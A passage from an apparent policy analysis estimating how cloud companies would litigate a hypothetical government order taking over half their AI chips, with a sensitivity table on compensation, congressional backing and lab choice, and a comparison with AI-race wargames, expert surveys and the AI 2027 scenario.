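At the assumed sale price of $20,000 for each H100-equivalent, the government would pay less to buy the chips than to rent them for a year. Rent also covers electricity, buildings and staff, and in 2026 it included a premium for the shortage. Companies facing a forced sale would want a price based on the chips' future earnings, while the government would offer the cost of buying the same chips new. The two prices could differ by over $100 billion, enough to keep a compensation claim going for years.

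No comparable figure exists for the labs, because DeepMind has no share price and much of its value to Alphabet lies in the search business. Alphabet is at least as likely as Meta to sue over the merger, because DeepMind is worth more to it than an antitrust settlement.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the order for half the chips.

| Change | Companies that sue within 30 days | Chance that a suspension survives emergency appeals |
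|---|---|---|
| None | About 2 | 20–40% |
| The government pays market rent every month | 0 or 1 | 10–25% |
| The government pays a token sum | 3 or 4 | 30–50% |
| A war or an AI disaster came shortly before | 1 or 2 | 10–25% |
| The chips go to Anthropic | About 2 | 20–40% |
| The chips go to Google DeepMind | About 2 | 20–40% |
| Congress passes a law authorizing the order | 1 or 2 | Under 10% |
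| The rental price is $2 or $5.97 | About 2 | 20–40% |

The number of lawsuits depends most on how much the government pays. Half of Alphabet's chips rent for about $164 million a day. If the government pays a token sum, one day's delay is worth more to Alphabet than the tens of millions a lawsuit costs. With a 30 percent chance of a lasting suspension, the suit would be worth up to $18 billion a year, and only retaliation that costs more should deter the board. If the government pays $2 when the market price is $2.74, the shortfall is about $16 billion a year and the suit is worth about $5 billion. At full market rent, the suit saves no money. A company could also recover unpaid rent later in the Court of Federal Claims, so these values are somewhat too high, but their order would not change.

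**Congress's support** matters most in determining who wins. A new law authorizing the order would remove the companies' best argument, that the president lacks the authority to issue it, and leave them mostly with claims for compensation. Some would still sue over the amount.

A war or disaster has a smaller effect on both columns. Judges defer more in wartime, as the Washington appeals court did in Anthropic's case, and executives who had just seen an AI system cause a catastrophe might want the project to succeed. Fear would do less to make shareholders accept the order if the companies weren't paid.

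The choice of lab determines which companies fight the order but hardly changes how many do. If the lab were Anthropic instead of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft would roughly swap roles. If it were DeepMind, Alphabet would drop out of the fight and Microsoft or Amazon would probably sue in its place.

The rental price changes the government's bill more than any other assumption in the table, from $117 billion to $348 billion. It has little effect on the companies' resistance as long as the payment rises and falls with the market price. If Congress refused to pay the higher sum, a higher rental price would increase resistance, because an official with a fixed budget would offer a smaller fraction of the rent.

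### What wargames and surveys add

No published wargame or expert survey appears to have measured how hard cloud companies would resist an order for their compute. The closest evidence comes from role-playing exercises about AI races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. It lists the difficulty of aligning corporate and national interests as a recurring pattern. That fits the expectation of conflict but doesn't show how often companies would sue or refuse. Players also have no shareholders, customers or contracts to protect, so they may hand over a company's data centers more readily than real executives would.

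Most surveys have not covered what a parent company would do if it lost its chips. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), for example, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts how AI labs should behave, having them rate 50 practices such as risk assessments before release.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises, the companies accept token payments and file no lawsuits. Under the invented order above, the chance that none of the four sues is only 5 to 15 percent. The results differ because the scenario also has a frightened public, months of private negotiation and places for the executives in the project. Adding all three to the invented case raises the chance of no lawsuit to perhaps 20 to 40 percent. A lawsuit would remain more likely than not, because token payments would still leave shareholders with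 a loss of up to $160 billion a year.
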